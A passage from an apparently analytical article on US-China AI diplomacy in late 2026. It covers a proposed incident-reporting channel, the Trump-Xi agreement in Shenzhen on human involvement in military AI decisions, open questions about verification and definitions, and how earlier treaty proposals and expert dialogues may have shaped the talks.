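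A warning could also reveal what a country's AI systems can do or where its networks are weak. Triolo thought that the channel could remain useful when relations were tense, but that its survival would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, added that a message about nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly, so the channel would need both an office to receive warnings and rules for passing them upward.

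In China, 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account linked to state television, set out a possible agenda in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US-China AI dialogue will discuss in November"). It argued that a policy window had opened and that the remaining question was how to use it. Someone connected with the Chinese negotiators told the account that time had been very short in September and that the two sides planned to get to specifics in November. The two sides could classify risks by severity, then settle which incidents to report, how fast, with what information, and what would happen to a side that failed to report. The account also wanted more countries to have a say in AI governance.

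The last of these was unlikely to appeal to the US government. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

### What happened in November

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

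No written statement released after the meeting included this agreement, according to VOA. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("An algorithm must not decide about life and death") notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account did not mention specific limits on military systems. The article compares the agreement with the one Biden and Xi reached in November 2024 that people must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers far more operations but is less specific about what it forbids.

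It is unclear, for example, whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to approve every strike. If he approved a list of 600 targets in an hour, he would have six seconds for each, and software would in practice have chosen them. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance. The verification methods for data centres would hardly help, because a chip register can't show whether an officer read a recommendation before accepting it.

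Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA there were still too few concrete scenarios of how AI mistakes could start or escalate a war. "We should do this homework before paying a terrible price," he said. Military officers and engineers could write such scenarios without waiting for a treaty, and doing so would show which decisions the word "major" has to cover.

The Shenzhen meeting may not have been the exchange that the governments had promised in September. United Daily News (2026), in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("US-China AI dialogue takes the stage"), reported that they had confirmed a separate dialogue for 27 November and were preparing it through their trade mechanism. Three days before that date, Gilad Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What the US-China AI dialogue should discuss next"), a commentary for the Chinese magazine Caixin, proposed that the next subject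 worth discussing was what developers must do before they release a system. Neither government appears to have published an account of a meeting on the 27th by early December, so it is uncertain whether the dialogue took place and what it produced. There was also no public sign by then that the governments had agreed on a definition of an incident.

A slow start wouldn't be unusual. Trade officials have far more practice with tariffs than with AI incidents, yet the Board of Trade that the two countries set up after their leaders met in May held its first meeting, by video, only on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

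### Which preparations the governments used

The incident channel resembles several earlier proposals. Miotti's 2023 treaty proposal included a hotline, Scher and colleagues recommended one between American and Chinese officials, and Godek and Elmgren wanted a permanent forum with a narrow agenda. Any of these might have influenced the officials who designed the channel, but the published record doesn't show that they did, and hotlines have been familiar since the Cold War. The two governments did not adopt the cap on training or the register of chips proposed in the longer drafts.

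It is also difficult to trace the influence of particular experts. The agenda described by 玉渊谭天 overlaps with subjects that Chinese and American scholars had discussed for years, and 玉渊谭天 had interviewed participants in unofficial dialogues. This makes some influence plausible, but it doesn't show that the negotiators read the scholars' definitions or that anyone from those dialogues was present at the negotiations. The clearest link to earlier work is in model testing, where Bessent wanted to exchange methods that government institutes and companies had spent three years developing.

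More draft treaties would probably not have changed much in Shenzhen. Chan told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's modest results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allowed.

But a much shorter text could have been useful. The governments had agreed to create a channel but had not defined an incident, set a deadline for reporting one, or listed the people who would answer. A few engineers and diplomats could draft all of that in a couple of weeks, including a form for unconfirmed warnings. They could then test it on the Hugging Face break-in to see whether the message would have arrived in time.
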